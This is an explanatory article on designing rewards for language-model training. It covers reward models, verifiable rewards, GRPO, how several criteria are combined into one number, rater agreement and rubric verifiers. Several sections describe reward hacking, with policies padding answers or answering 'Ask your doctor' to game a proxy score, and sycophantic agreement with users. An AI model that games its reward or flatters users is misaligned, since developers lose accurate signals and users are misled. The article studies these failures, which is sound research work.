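# One Reward Score or Several: Training Feedback When Some Criteria Can Be Checked and Others Are Matters of Taste

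## Reward signals and where several judgments become one number

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, a scoring procedure gives the action a number, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring actions more likely. For a language model, the action is a written response to a prompt, and the number is called the reward. The model being trained, called the policy, determines how probable each possible response is. Developers apply this training to a model that can already predict text and follow instructions.

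Some of the qualities rewarded in training are checkable criteria, which a program or a comparison with a known answer can settle, such as whether a sum is right or whether a text keeps to a word limit. Others are taste criteria, on which informed people can still disagree after seeing the same facts, such as whether a letter sounds kind. Ordinary requests tend to involve both.

A summary of a medical trial written for a patient might need to state the right dose, stay under 150 words, and read warmly. The dose can be checked against the trial report. If the report gives 20 mg once a day, a summary that says 20 mg twice a day is wrong. Checking still requires interpreting the summary, since "twenty milligrams each morning" is also right, but the correct dose is not in doubt. The length can be checked by counting words. Warmth has no reference to check against. One nurse may find "you might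 feel a bit queasy at first, and that's normal" reassuring and another may find it condescending, without either being wrong about a fact. A factored reward is a list with one entry for each criterion, while a scalar reward is one number for the whole summary.

### Learning a score from comparisons

People can read two summaries and pick the warmer one, even though nobody can write a program that measures warmth. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from choices like that. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) breaks the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can respond to users' questions. They then collect human preferences between responses and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts a score for any response. Finally, they have the language model write responses, score these with the reward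 model, and adjust the language model toward higher scores.

The link between choices and scores usually comes from the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons. It assumes that each item has a hidden positive strength p, and that a judge prefers item A to item B with probability p_A / (p_A + p_B). If the score r is the logarithm of the strength, the same formula becomes

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)),

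which is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Suppose the reward model gives one summary 2.0 and another 1.0. The difference is 1, and the formula predicts that a rater will choose the first summary about 73% of the time. A difference of 3 would put the figure at 95%, and equal scores at 50%.

Training uses the same formula to fit the scores to the raters' choices. For each pair in the data, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose the summary that scored 2.0, the loss is 0.31. If the rater chose the other one, the loss is 1.31, and the training step pushes the two scores toward each other. Over enough such pairs, their order reverses. Lambert describes the usual reward model as a language model with a small extra layer that turns its internal state at the end of the response into one number.

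The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 12 and 11 predict the same 73% probability as scores of 2 and 1, so a score of 2.0 means nothing by itself. This doesn't matter when the reward model is used alone, but it complicates adding the model's score to the result of a word-limit check that returns 0 or 1.

### Rewards that a program can check

Checkable criteria do not require human comparisons. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a verifier, a procedure that decides whether a response meets the criterion. One of Lambert's examples asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is 77 and 0 otherwise. Another example asks for a function that returns Fibonacci numbers, and the verifier runs the submitted code on a few inputs with known outputs. Some developers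 give a reward only if every test passes, while others scale the reward to the proportion of tests passed.

Lambert was on the team that coined the term, and recalls that they first planned to name the method after "ground truth" rewards. The broader name fits better because many different programs compute Fibonacci numbers correctly, and all of them can pass the same tests without anyone having written down a single correct answer.

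The verifiers in these examples are deterministic programs, so the same response always gets the same verdict. A language model can also serve as the verifier, which makes checking harder to distinguish from judging. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues, 2026) uses the phrase "semi-verifiable rewards" for medical, legal and financial questions on which a language model decides whether a response meets each criterion on a written list. A model verifier could also give a yes or no on warmth. The training data would record that answer as a 1 or a 0, just like the word counter's, but warmth would still be a matter of taste.

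### From a reward to an update

A reward of 1 does not yet tell the training algorithm what to do. If every attempt at an easy question earns 1, one more success is no news. Algorithms therefore work with an advantage, which measures how much better a response did than some baseline. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains an additional large model to estimate that baseline. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper way, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO): sample several responses to the same prompt and use their own average. The advantage of response i is

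A_i = (r_i − group mean) / (group standard deviation).

Suppose the policy attempts an arithmetic problem four times and only the first response is correct. The rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct response gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. GRPO applies a response's advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in it, so the update makes the whole correct response more likely and the wrong ones less likely, within limits on how much one step can change the policy. The *DeepSeekMath* experiments used groups of 64 responses.

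Dividing by the standard deviation has effects that matter when there are several rewards. If the correct answer had earned a reward of 10 instead of 1, the advantages would have been the same, because the standard deviation grows in proportion to the rewards. If two of the four attempts had been right, the advantages would have been +1 and −1, so a correct attempt is reinforced more strongly when it is the only one. Lambert treats this as a bias toward questions that the policy almost always gets right or almost always gets wrong. Some developers drop the division for that reason, though Lambert points out that hard questions solved by only one attempt in many may be the ones most worth learning from. If all four attempts succeed or all four fail, every advantage is zero, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes that the group then contributes nothing to learning, apart from any penalty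 for drifting away from the starting model.

Published figures also depend on whether the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by n or by n − 1. Using n − 1 changes the +1.73 and −0.58 above to +1.5 and −0.5. *OR Else* (2026) lists this choice, along with group size and the diversity of the rewards, among the things that affect the estimate.

### Four places where the scores collapse

GRPO's formula takes one reward, r, per response. *Decomposer* (2026), a paper on turning music into programs, describes the usual practice for combining several reward components as taking their weighted sum and then normalizing the total. The need for one number extends beyond GRPO, because an update has to make a given response either more likely or less likely by some amount. It cannot make the same text more likely for its dose and less likely for its tone.

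Developers can postpone combining rewards into one number. In *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) object that even methods with adaptive weights combine all rewards into one scalar before each update. Their system, PRISM, trains one "positive" policy per reward and a shared "negative" policy that learns what failure on any of the rewards looks like. All the policies use the same underlying model with different learned prefixes. To choose each word, PRISM takes a weighted sum of the positive policies' scores for each candidate and subtracts the negative policy's score. Because these weights apply when the model writes, a developer can change them without retraining. The negative policy, however, still learns from one number that combines all the rewards. On science questions scored for accuracy and format, PRISM beat the best competing method by 17.8 points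 with a model of 1.5 billion parameters, but by only 0.6 points with a model of 3 billion, so its value for large models remains uncertain.

In practice, it matters when a reward design combines its separate judgments into one number. The later it does so, the more of those judgments remain for a person to inspect, whether or not the policy learns anything from them.

A rater can combine several judgments before recording any score. A person asked which of two summaries is better weighs dose, length and tone by an unwritten rule, then gives a single choice. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), a study of models that condense Reddit posts, had labelers rate summaries for coverage, accuracy and coherence as well as overall quality. The separate ratings show, as the overall rating alone could not, that the models trained on human feedback beat the ordinary supervised models on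 every dimension, with the clearest gain in coverage.

Even if raters score each attribute separately, the reward model may combine the scores into one number. *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compares two designs. A Bradley-Terry model outputs a single score and is trained on choices between responses. A multi-objective model outputs a score for each attribute, such as helpfulness, coherence and verbosity, and is trained to minimize the squared error between its predictions and the ratings in the data. Zhang and colleagues build a model with both kinds of output and test three ways to compute a reward from it: the Bradley-Terry score alone, the mean of the attribute scores, or an average that includes both. In all three cases, the policy receives one number. A developer can log and study the attribute scores, but a policy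 trained on their mean gets no information about which attribute went up.

An aggregation rule is an explicit formula that turns the list of rewards into the training reward. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (Li, Woo and colleagues, 2026) represents it as a function f from K numbers to one. For the health questions in their study, Plesner and colleagues multiply each yes-or-no verdict by a weight, which is negative for undesirable behavior, add up the results, and divide by the total of the positive weights. Anyone can read and dispute such a rule, unlike the private one a rater uses. It can still be unsafe, because a plain sum can rise while correctness falls.

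Finally, the advantage calculation can erase distinctions that the aggregation rule preserved. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest case, with two responses and two rewards that are each 0 or 1. If the totals are 0 and 1, GRPO's advantages are −0.71 and +0.71 (with the n − 1 convention). If the totals are 0 and 2, the advantages are the same, although the better response has now met both criteria instead of one. The paper proposes normalizing each reward within the group before adding the results, which gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

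Adding the rewards before computing the advantage also hides which criterion a response met. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captions, proves that many different lists of rewards then produce the same advantage. With equal weights, a right answer in the wrong format gets the same advantage as a wrong answer in the right format.

Normalizing each reward first helps with this only up to a point, because the rewards are still added afterward. Liu and colleagues give a group of three responses in which the first reward is 1, 1, 0 and the second is 0, 0, 1. Every total is 1, so GRPO learns nothing from the group. They write that their method would produce non-zero advantages, which is true for each reward separately. The normalized values are 0.58, 0.58, −1.15 for the first reward and −0.58, −0.58, 1.15 for the second. But these lists are exact opposites, so they cancel when the method adds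 them with equal weights, and the policy again learns nothing. With unequal weights they would not cancel, but which responses the policy learned to favor would then depend on the weights.

### Reward hacking

Whatever route the number takes, it stands in for something people want and cannot measure directly. The measured reward is the proxy, and the thing people want is the true reward. Reward hacking, or gaming, means raising the first while the second falls. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the idea its first formal definition. Write J(π) for the average reward that a policy π earns. A proxy and a true reward are a hackable pair, relative to a given set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

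J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′).

In words, the proxy and the true reward rank the two policies in opposite order. A tie on either side does not count.

In their example, a robot cleans a house whose owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 each. If the proxy rewards only the attic, it is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic (1) above cleaning the other two rooms (0), while the owner ranks them the other way, at 1 and 2. If the proxy rewards the attic and the bedroom but not the kitchen, no such reversal exists among the robot's fixed plans. So an incomplete proxy can be safe, as long as what it omits never outweighs what it includes.

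That safety disappears once the robot may act at random. Suppose one policy flips a coin, cleans the attic on heads, and does nothing on tails. It averages 0.5 on both rewards. A policy that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy and 1 on the owner's reward, so the two rewards rank these policies in opposite orders. Skalse and colleagues prove that in finite environments, over the set of all policies including randomized ones, a pair of rewards is unhackable only if both rank every policy alike or one ranks all policies as equal. A language model samples its words at random, so the randomized case applies to it.

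Taken literally, this definition makes nearly every usable reward hackable, and Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict". It establishes that a reversal exists somewhere among the possible policies, but they leave to experiment whether training will find it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) takes the criticism further and adds two requirements. The proxy should have been a reasonable stand-in to begin with, since nobody would call it hacking if a developer rewarded the exact opposite of the goal and got it. There should also be a level of true reward below which the result counts as hacking, because a policy that falls a little short of the best possible has not hacked anything.

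The definition is still useful as a test for comparing two policies. Suppose the proxy in the medical summary example is the word counter alone. One policy writes accurate, kind summaries but exceeds 150 words one time in ten, so it averages 0.9. Another replies "Ask your doctor" every time and averages 1. The second policy scores higher, though patients would prefer the first. Li and colleagues apply the same definition with the combined reward as the proxy. This includes a less obvious case, in which every component measures something people want but the formula that combines them reverses the ranking.

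## What a single overall score learns and misses

A preference label records which of two summaries was preferred, but not whether the dose, the length or the tone decided it. A reward model can still learn the reasons from many varied pairs, because one summary will sometimes have the better dose and the other the better tone. It cannot separate the effects of two qualities that always occur together.

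### When correct answers are also longer

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 pairs of answers to medical questions. Each pair has one right answer and one wrong one, and the right one is always longer, because the people who knew the answer also explained it. Raters choose the right answer 88% of the time. A simple reward model gives an answer *a* points for being right and *b* points for being long. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a score difference of 2 predicts 88%, so training pushes *a* + *b* toward 2. The data don't determine how those 2 points are split between *a* and *b*.

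| Points for being right (*a*) | Points for being long (*b*) | Right and long beats wrong and short | Right and short beats wrong and long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 88% | 88% |
| 1 | 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 2 | 88% | 12% |

All three versions have the same loss on the training pairs, and their losses would still be equal after training on another 10,000 pairs of the same kind. They differ only in the last column, which covers a kind of pair the raters never saw. A policy trained on the third version would learn to pad its answers.

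How training divides the credit between correctness and length depends more on the reward model than on the raters. If the model represents both equally strongly and their points start at zero, ordinary gradient descent gives each 1 point. If it represents length three times as strongly, the weight on length grows three times as fast, and each unit of that weight moves the score three times as far. Length then gets nine times the credit, 1.8 points to 0.2, and a short right answer beats a long wrong one only 17% of the time. A neural network can detect length far more easily than it can check a dose, so the error is more likely to favor length.

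Fifty pairs with a short right answer and a long wrong one would separate correctness from length in this example. But real responses differ in far more than two ways, and a developer rarely knows in advance which combinations to collect.

### Length, confidence and agreement

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) reports something close to the toy example. One of its datasets, WebGPT, holds human preferences between long answers to open questions. The longer answer won only 55.7% of the time, yet a reward model trained on those labels gave scores that had a 0.72 correlation with length among answers to the same question. The model's predictions stayed close to 50-50 on most training pairs. When it was confident, even when it was wrong, it mostly favored the longer answer.

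The policy then gained reward largely by writing longer answers, which grew from 100 tokens to 230. When Singhal and colleagues compared answers of similar length, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, though 53% remained on technical questions from Stack Exchange. They also trained a policy without the reward model, rewarding it only for getting close to a target length. That policy beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, against 58% for the one trained with the full reward model. Language models judged these comparisons and may also be biased toward longer answers.

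Balancing the data helped in some cases. On WebGPT, it removed the reward model's correlation with length but also cut its accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On Stack Exchange, the policy trained with balanced data wrote much shorter answers than the standard one and still won 57% of comparisons against it. These were 7-billion-parameter models from 2023, so the exact figures are out of date, but a small imbalance in labels can still grow into a large one in scores.

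Confidence has a similar effect, both on the overall score and on judgments of factual accuracy. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, instructed models to write either authoritatively or cautiously. Crowdworkers then marked factual errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples themselves. The crowdworkers missed errors in general, and missed more in assertive text. They reported more errors in cautious text than in ordinary outputs, although the researchers found fewer. Ratings of overall quality correlated at 0.68 with ratings of assertiveness. The crowdworkers were answering a specific question about facts, so asking about factuality separately did not remove the bias. Raters with a source to check against would have had a better chance of spotting the errors.

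The third bias is toward agreement with the user, which is called sycophancy when the agreement is unwarranted. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of responses from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or more empathetic. They then fitted a model to predict from those labels which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features, though no single feature changed the probability that a response was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also made a response more likely to be preferred.

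They also tested the preference model behind Claude 2 on popular misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction included an explanation, the agreeing answer usually lost, and even on the hardest misconceptions it won only 45% of the time. Much of the 95% therefore probably came from a preference for explanation over a bare statement, with causes mixed together as in the toy example. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) groups length, assertiveness and agreement as features that earn higher ratings though no one asked raters to judge them.

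Later work found that the preference for agreeable responses is smaller than earlier results suggested and varies by dataset. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) first checked whether the user was right, since agreeing with a correct claim is no fault. They subtracted the share of pairs in which the preferred response was less agreeable from the share in which it was more agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in Anthropic's data, 8.6 in votes from the public site Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset from annotators in five countries. It was often largest where agreement was appropriate. On false moral or interpersonal claims, however, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment, so the result depends heavily on the raters and the instructions they get.

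Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn of the same problem as in the toy example, but with agreement instead of length. When many users in a dataset are correct, responses that agree with them can earn higher rewards for good reasons, yet a model trained on those rewards can still learn to agree with users whether or not they are right.

Preference labels may account for only part of a finished model's sycophancy. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three sycophancy tests on three open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training. Most of the sycophancy was already there after supervised fine-tuning, the stage in which a model imitates example answers. Preference training raised it in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four. In that stage, these models learned directly from preference pairs, without a separate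 reward model, so the result may not fully apply to RLHF. Still, it suggests that replacing the overall score is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy.

Written criteria can also lead a model to agree inappropriately. In a small experiment, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose values that seemed likely to make a judge favor agreement, such as supportiveness and empathy, and trained a model on rubrics that emphasized them. That model agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained on rubrics that played those values down.

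### Taste with the errors removed

Those biases concern what a reward model learns too well. To find out what it misses, Ying, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to build pairs that could be judged only on taste. *Beyond Correctness* presents their benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, which comes from ByteDance Seed, an AI research group at TikTok's parent company, and M-A-P, an open-source research community. They first released it in October 2025 and revised the paper in January 2026.

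Two writing instructors outlined tasks in 51 categories, from poems to product manuals, and a language model expanded the outlines into full requests. Twenty models wrote five responses to each request. An automatic screen removed about 15% of the responses for bad grammar, factual inconsistencies or ignoring the request. Eleven trained annotators scored responses from 0 to 3, where 2 meant competent but predictable and 3 meant creative enough to publish. A pair of responses entered the benchmark if at least two of three annotators agreed on which was better, the scores differed by at least a point, and a check found no confounding difference such as a large gap in length. This left 1,200 English pairs and 600 Chinese pairs.

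Four reward models that output a score without first writing any reasoning picked the preferred text 52.7% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing. Reward models reach about 95% on the objective tasks of RewardBench, an older benchmark. Ying and colleagues conclude that current training mostly teaches reward models to detect errors.

The low average is informative, but the details are messier:

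- One of the four, RM-Mistral-7B, scored 62.6% in English. Guessing on 1,200 pairs would almost always land between 47% and 53%, so this model had learned something about taste.
- Another, AceMath-7B, is a reward model for mathematics, and nobody should expect it to judge poems.
- AceMath's English results match those of Skywork-Gemma-2-27B to the decimal in seven of eight genres, and the eighth differs by exactly one point. This looks like a copying error. Dropping either row would raise the average only to about 53.5%.
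- The length matching was loose. The preferred English texts average 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, although the medians, 962 and 792, are closer.

The abstract compares the 52.7% with 81.8% for "generative" reward models, which write out reasoning before giving a verdict. But 81.8% is one such model's result on the English pairs. The three generative models range from 50.3% to 81.8% and average about 65% over both languages. Their average advantage over the score-only group is about 12 points, rather than the 29 implied by the abstract.

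Even the best result may not be reliable. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports only 59.8% on the benchmark for the same model, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, which is lower than its original scores in both English and Chinese. The paper's own system, which writes a list of criteria before comparing two texts, scored 63.2%. *RMGAP* (2026), a benchmark of varied preferences, reverses the ordering. Its score-only models maintained their performance on writing tasks, while its generative models did worse on them than on reasoning tasks.

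A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs also doesn't reliably predict how well it performs in use. In creative-writing experiments, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) found that judges trained to reason first were more accurate on such pairs than judges that weren't, but did worse downstream. The standard for good writing was set by a model from the same family as the judges, which answered without reasoning. The reversal may therefore partly reflect a resemblance between models rather than the preferences of human readers.

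Newer general-purpose models have not closed the gap. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge setups on 526 of the pairs. Without a rubric, GPT-5.2 had an accuracy of 52.7%, and on 46% of pairs it chose the same position after the researchers swapped the order of the texts. The effect of adding a rubric depended on the task. On creative writing, where the judgments are matters of taste, the judges' average accuracy barely changed, from 57.7% to 57.8%. On one set of research reports, where good work has more explicit marks, it rose from 54.8% to 70.8%. Rubrics made the judges less accurate on medical reviews and on the content of scientific surveys.

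A model used as a judge will pick one of two options even when neither is better. In *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs*, Blumer, Kumar and colleagues (2026) asked models to choose between equally acceptable options, such as two baby names, using 50 paraphrases of one question. Claude Haiku 4.5 picked the name that came first 82% of the time. Four of the five models favored names that start with a vowel in about three-quarters of comparisons. The wording of the question also changed which of these biases appeared. A training reward based on such a judge would reflect its biases as well as any real sense of style.

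### The case for keeping one score

None of this shows that several scores would do better than one. The generative models in WritingPreferenceBench also end with one verdict, so the benchmark compares ways of reaching a single judgment. A single judgment also has advantages.

A rater who gives one overall score can respond to qualities that nobody thought to list. A nurse might prefer a summary because it puts the warning before the dose, even if no rubric mentions order. The rater can also let one quality change the value of another, treating warmth as worthless when the dose is wrong and valuable when it is right. With separate scores, a developer would have to write that rule down. Overall preferences are also easy to collect, and some already exist. Singhal and colleagues took 100,000 Stack Exchange pairs from users' upvotes, which rate each answer as a whole.

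Data from Sharma and colleagues can be used to test the first two advantages. Their predictor used only the 23 listed features and added them up with fixed weights, so it could not represent interactions. It correctly predicted 71.3% of held-out human choices. A 52-billion-parameter preference model, trained on the same data but given the full responses, correctly predicted about 72%. If unlisted qualities or interactions had decided many of those choices in a way a model could learn, the larger model should have been noticeably more accurate.

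That is fairly strong evidence that a good list of criteria can replace an overall score for ordinary helpfulness. The evidence is weaker for creative work, where the list is harder to write. Both models mispredicted more than a quarter of the raters' choices, and some of those choices may reflect qualities that neither model captured. The weights on the 23 features also came from the raters' overall choices, so even a developer who scores every criterion separately may want some overall preferences to learn how much each one counts.

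However, those learned weights may not be the ones the developer wants. Hosking and colleagues had one group mark ten types of error and another give the same outputs an overall score from 1 to 5. Six of the error types lowered the overall score, and the other four were very rare, so the score covered the error types well. But refusing a reasonable request lowered the score the most, while factual errors and misstatements of the source text lowered it much less, which would be a poor weighting for a medical summary.

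Teachers who mark essays face the same choice. In holistic marking, an examiner gives the whole essay one grade. In analytic marking, the examiner grades argument, organization and grammar separately, and a formula combines the grades. The extra work is worthwhile only if the separate grades provide different information. The halo effect makes them less distinct, because an examiner who likes an essay overall tends to raise the grade for each part.

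The error marking by Hosking and colleagues was a kind of analytic marking, applied to summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides instead of student essays. Agreement between raters ranged from 0.94 for refusals to 0.64 for factual errors, where 1 is perfect agreement. Factuality is in principle the more checkable of the two, but checking takes work that a hurried rater may skip. Low agreement on a criterion is therefore poor evidence that it is a matter of taste.

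Hosking and colleagues also tested for the halo effect by including, in some pairs, a response that the same model had written for a different request. Such a response deserves a low mark for relevance, but the swap makes it no less accurate or consistent with itself. Raters marked it down for relevance, but also for factual errors and self-contradiction. They didn't mark it down for repetition or formatting, so the halo effect was partial. Still, it affected ratings of factual accuracy, which matters a great deal, and it appeared even though nobody had asked these raters for an overall score. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, more examples and trained raters as partial remedies. A developer can avoid the problem for the dose or the word count by checking them with a program, which forms no overall impression of the summary, but tone still needs a judge who does form one.

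## Sorting criteria and giving each one a suitable judge

A developer who scores several criteria separately has to choose a program, a language model, a person, or some combination to score each one. Developers usually sort the criteria into two groups. The training system *IFDECORATOR* (2025) prompts a language model to separate "hard" constraints, such as exactly 100 words, from "soft" ones, such as emotional tone. *VerIF* (2025) tested this division on a benchmark of instructions. Code was more accurate on length, format and keywords, a language model was more accurate on style and content, and using each for the criteria it scored more accurately worked better than using either for everything.

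The medical summary's criteria fit better into four grades than into two piles. With two piles, the dose would go in the soft one even though it is checkable, because a simple program can't recognize every way of wording it. "Explains what to do about a missed dose" would go there too, next to "sounds warm", although two careful nurses would probably agree on whether the summary explains it.

| Grade | What settles it | Example | Who scores it |
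|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Direct check | A program reading the response | At most 150 words | Program |
| 2. Extracted value | A program, after a model finds the value in the response | The dose is 20 mg once a day | Model extracts, program compares |
| 3. Shared judgment | Informed readers, who reach the same verdict | Explains what to do about a missed dose | Judge with a written criterion |
| 4. Taste | Nothing: informed readers still differ | Sounds warm | Judge comparing two responses |

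For each criterion, the developer starts at the top grade and works down to the first grade that fits. A direct check has to be right in every case. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) applies that standard in its prompt, which tells a language model to write checking code only when it is "100% sure" that the code will verify the requirement perfectly. Any other requirement goes to a judge. An extracted value needs one identifiable item in the response, such as a number, a name or a time, and a known target to compare it with.

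Telling shared judgment from taste requires data on how much people agree, because a criterion's name is a poor guide. In *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026), human annotators agreed most about whether an answer was complete and least about whether it kept to its scope, an order few people would have guessed.

### Splitting "concise"

Some criteria, such as "concise," don't fit any one grade because the word covers several requirements. To separate them, the developer can imagine two people disagreeing about whether a summary is concise and ask what each would point to. If one points to the word count, a program can settle the disagreement. If one points to a warning that appears twice, the other can see the repetition and agree, so repetition belongs under shared judgment. If one only feels that the summary drags and the other doesn't,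 that part is a matter of taste.

A 150-word limit alone is a poor test of whether a summary is concise. It passes a 140-word summary that repeats its warning and fails a 160-word summary with no wasted sentences. But asking a judge to score concision as a whole mixes length and pace together again, and a summary over the limit may then lose credit twice, once from the word counter and once from the judge. The developer can avoid this by using the counter to check length and asking the judge only about pace, and only for summaries that have met the limit.

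### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It flatters raters who nearly always give the same answer, since they would often match by luck. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

Suppose two nurses independently read 100 summaries and say whether each one explains what to do about a missed dose. The table shows two possible batches.

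| | Mixed batch | Lopsided batch |
|---|---|---|
| Both say yes | 54 | 86 |
| Only the first says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Only the second says yes | 6 | 6 |
| Both say no | 34 | 2 |
| Observed agreement | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Expected by chance | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Kappa | 0.75 | 0.18 |

In the mixed batch, each nurse says yes to 60 summaries. If their answers were unrelated, both would say yes 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the time and no 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the time, so they would agree on 52%. They actually agree on 88%, which is 36 points above chance out of a possible 48, so kappa is 0.75. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), people generally accept values above 0.6 and call values above 0.8 strong. Fleiss's kappa applies the same idea to three or more raters.

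Kappa falls to 0.18 in the lopsided batch, although the nurses agree just as often and are no worse at the task. Almost every summary deserved a yes, so they had few chances to show that they could recognize a no. If both said yes to all 100, the formula would divide zero by zero, and *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that kappa is then undefined rather than perfect.

Another measure, AC1, estimates chance agreement differently and is less distorted by lopsided labels. For the nurses' lopsided batch it would be 0.86. A developer who looked only at kappa might wrongly treat the advice about missed doses as a matter of taste. It is safer to build a batch with a fair number of both answers and to report the raw agreement too.

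Low agreement between raters does not necessarily mean that a criterion is a matter of taste, as Hosking and colleagues' ratings of factual errors suggested. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded student research proposals on 36 criteria. Their raw weighted agreement was 0.787, but Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was only 0.198. They agreed least about content (the motivation, approach and methodology). Whether a method suits a research question is hard to judge, but it is not a matter of preference, as tone is.

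The developer therefore has to find out why raters disagree. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) finds that disagreement can come from ambiguous items, unclear task instructions, and annotators' preferences and mistakes. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined pairs of chatbot responses on which raters split and found that the causes included personal taste and disputes over format and refusals. Better instructions or a second look would remove some of these disagreements.

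*ToxiREX* (Schouten, Markov and Vossen, 2026) shows how to run that second look. Three annotators had labeled what Reddit comments implied about people. For 47 English comments, they reviewed their labels alongside the others' choices, corrected their own errors, and classified the disagreements. One question was what kind of thing a comment implied, such as a behavior or an inherent quality. The three had given identical answers for 38% of the comments, and chance-corrected agreement was just 0.06. Errors explained the disagreement in another 11% of comments. In a further 23%, the annotators decided that their different answers were all correct. Only 15% reflected a difference in perspective, and in most of the rest, an annotator fundamentally rejected someone else's reading.

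So more than half of the apparent disagreement went away on inspection. The sample is small, though, and the annotators were classifying their own disputes and had social reasons to call a colleague's answer reasonable. A developer who copies the method should then have the raters independently label a fresh batch under the improved instructions. For the medical summary, the nurses would also get the trial report, so that they have the same facts. Criteria on which the raters still disagree should be classed as matters of taste.

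### When agreement is too easy

High agreement can also mislead, because it can make good design seem hardly a matter of taste. TasteBench consists of 250 pairs of posters, brand designs, book covers and technical material, and experts picked the better-made item in each. *How to Build a Benchmark That Actually Measures Taste* (Wu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which three experts were unanimous on 247 pairs.

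But the preferred item came first in 95.6% of the pairs, so a program that always picked the first item would have achieved that score. A program that looked for a telltale word in the filenames would have scored 91.2%. Most of the pairs were also easy. When Wu and colleagues randomized the order for five AI models, all five still got every book, brand and technology pair right, and only the visual pairs separated them.

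Correcting for chance doesn't catch this. Fleiss's kappa for the pilot is about 0.9, because the formula doesn't account for how close the two items were. Shuffling the order and cleaning the filenames fixes the first two problems. Fixing the third requires pairs like those the judge will compare during training, where both responses come from the same policy and differ much less than a good poster and a bad one.

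### Extracting a value and checking it

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes RLR3, a Huawei system for training models that answer questions about images. RLR3 assigns a scorer to each criterion instead of to each task. It works in five steps.

1. Several AI models each draft a rubric for a question, and a further pass merges the drafts, keeping the items that most of them included. Each criterion has a description, a weight from 1 to 3, a reference answer, and a label of "essential" or "additional".
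2. If a program can check the criterion, it also gets a verifier tag. The tag names one of six small programs, which compare text, mathematical expressions, times, lists, boxes drawn on an image, or points on an image.
3. For a tagged criterion, a language model called the extractor reads the response and returns the value it finds, such as "18:15". The program compares that value with the target.
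4. For an untagged criterion, the same language model acts as a judge. It compares the response with a written reference and gives 0, 0.5 or 1.
5. A formula combines the scores into one reward, which GRPO then uses as usual.

In the data Yu and colleagues used to train the extractor and judge, 61% of the criteria had a verifier tag. Simply dividing the criteria into hard and soft would probably have sent many of those to a judge.

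RLR3 withholds the target from the extractor, which might otherwise copy it instead of finding a value in the response. It also withholds the image from both the extractor and the judge, because a language model given the image could work out the answer itself and then credit the response with an answer it didn't contain.

The extractor must also return a value from the response, not a verdict on it. Yu and colleagues give the example of a criterion that the response correctly describes a man as wearing a red hat and standing to the left of a bicycle. An extractor could answer "true", and a program could confirm that "true" equals "true". The language model would then have made the whole decision, even though the check looks deterministic. For the medical summary, the extractor should return "20 mg, once a day" rather than "the dose is correct".

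The choice of program matters too. RLR3's text comparison gives partial credit for similar strings, which suits transcribing a sign but not checking a number. Under the usual similarity measure, "200 mg" would score 0.83 against a target of "20 mg", since only one character differs. RLR3 uses this program only for text that appears in the image and uses an all-or-nothing comparison for numbers.

### Essential and additional criteria

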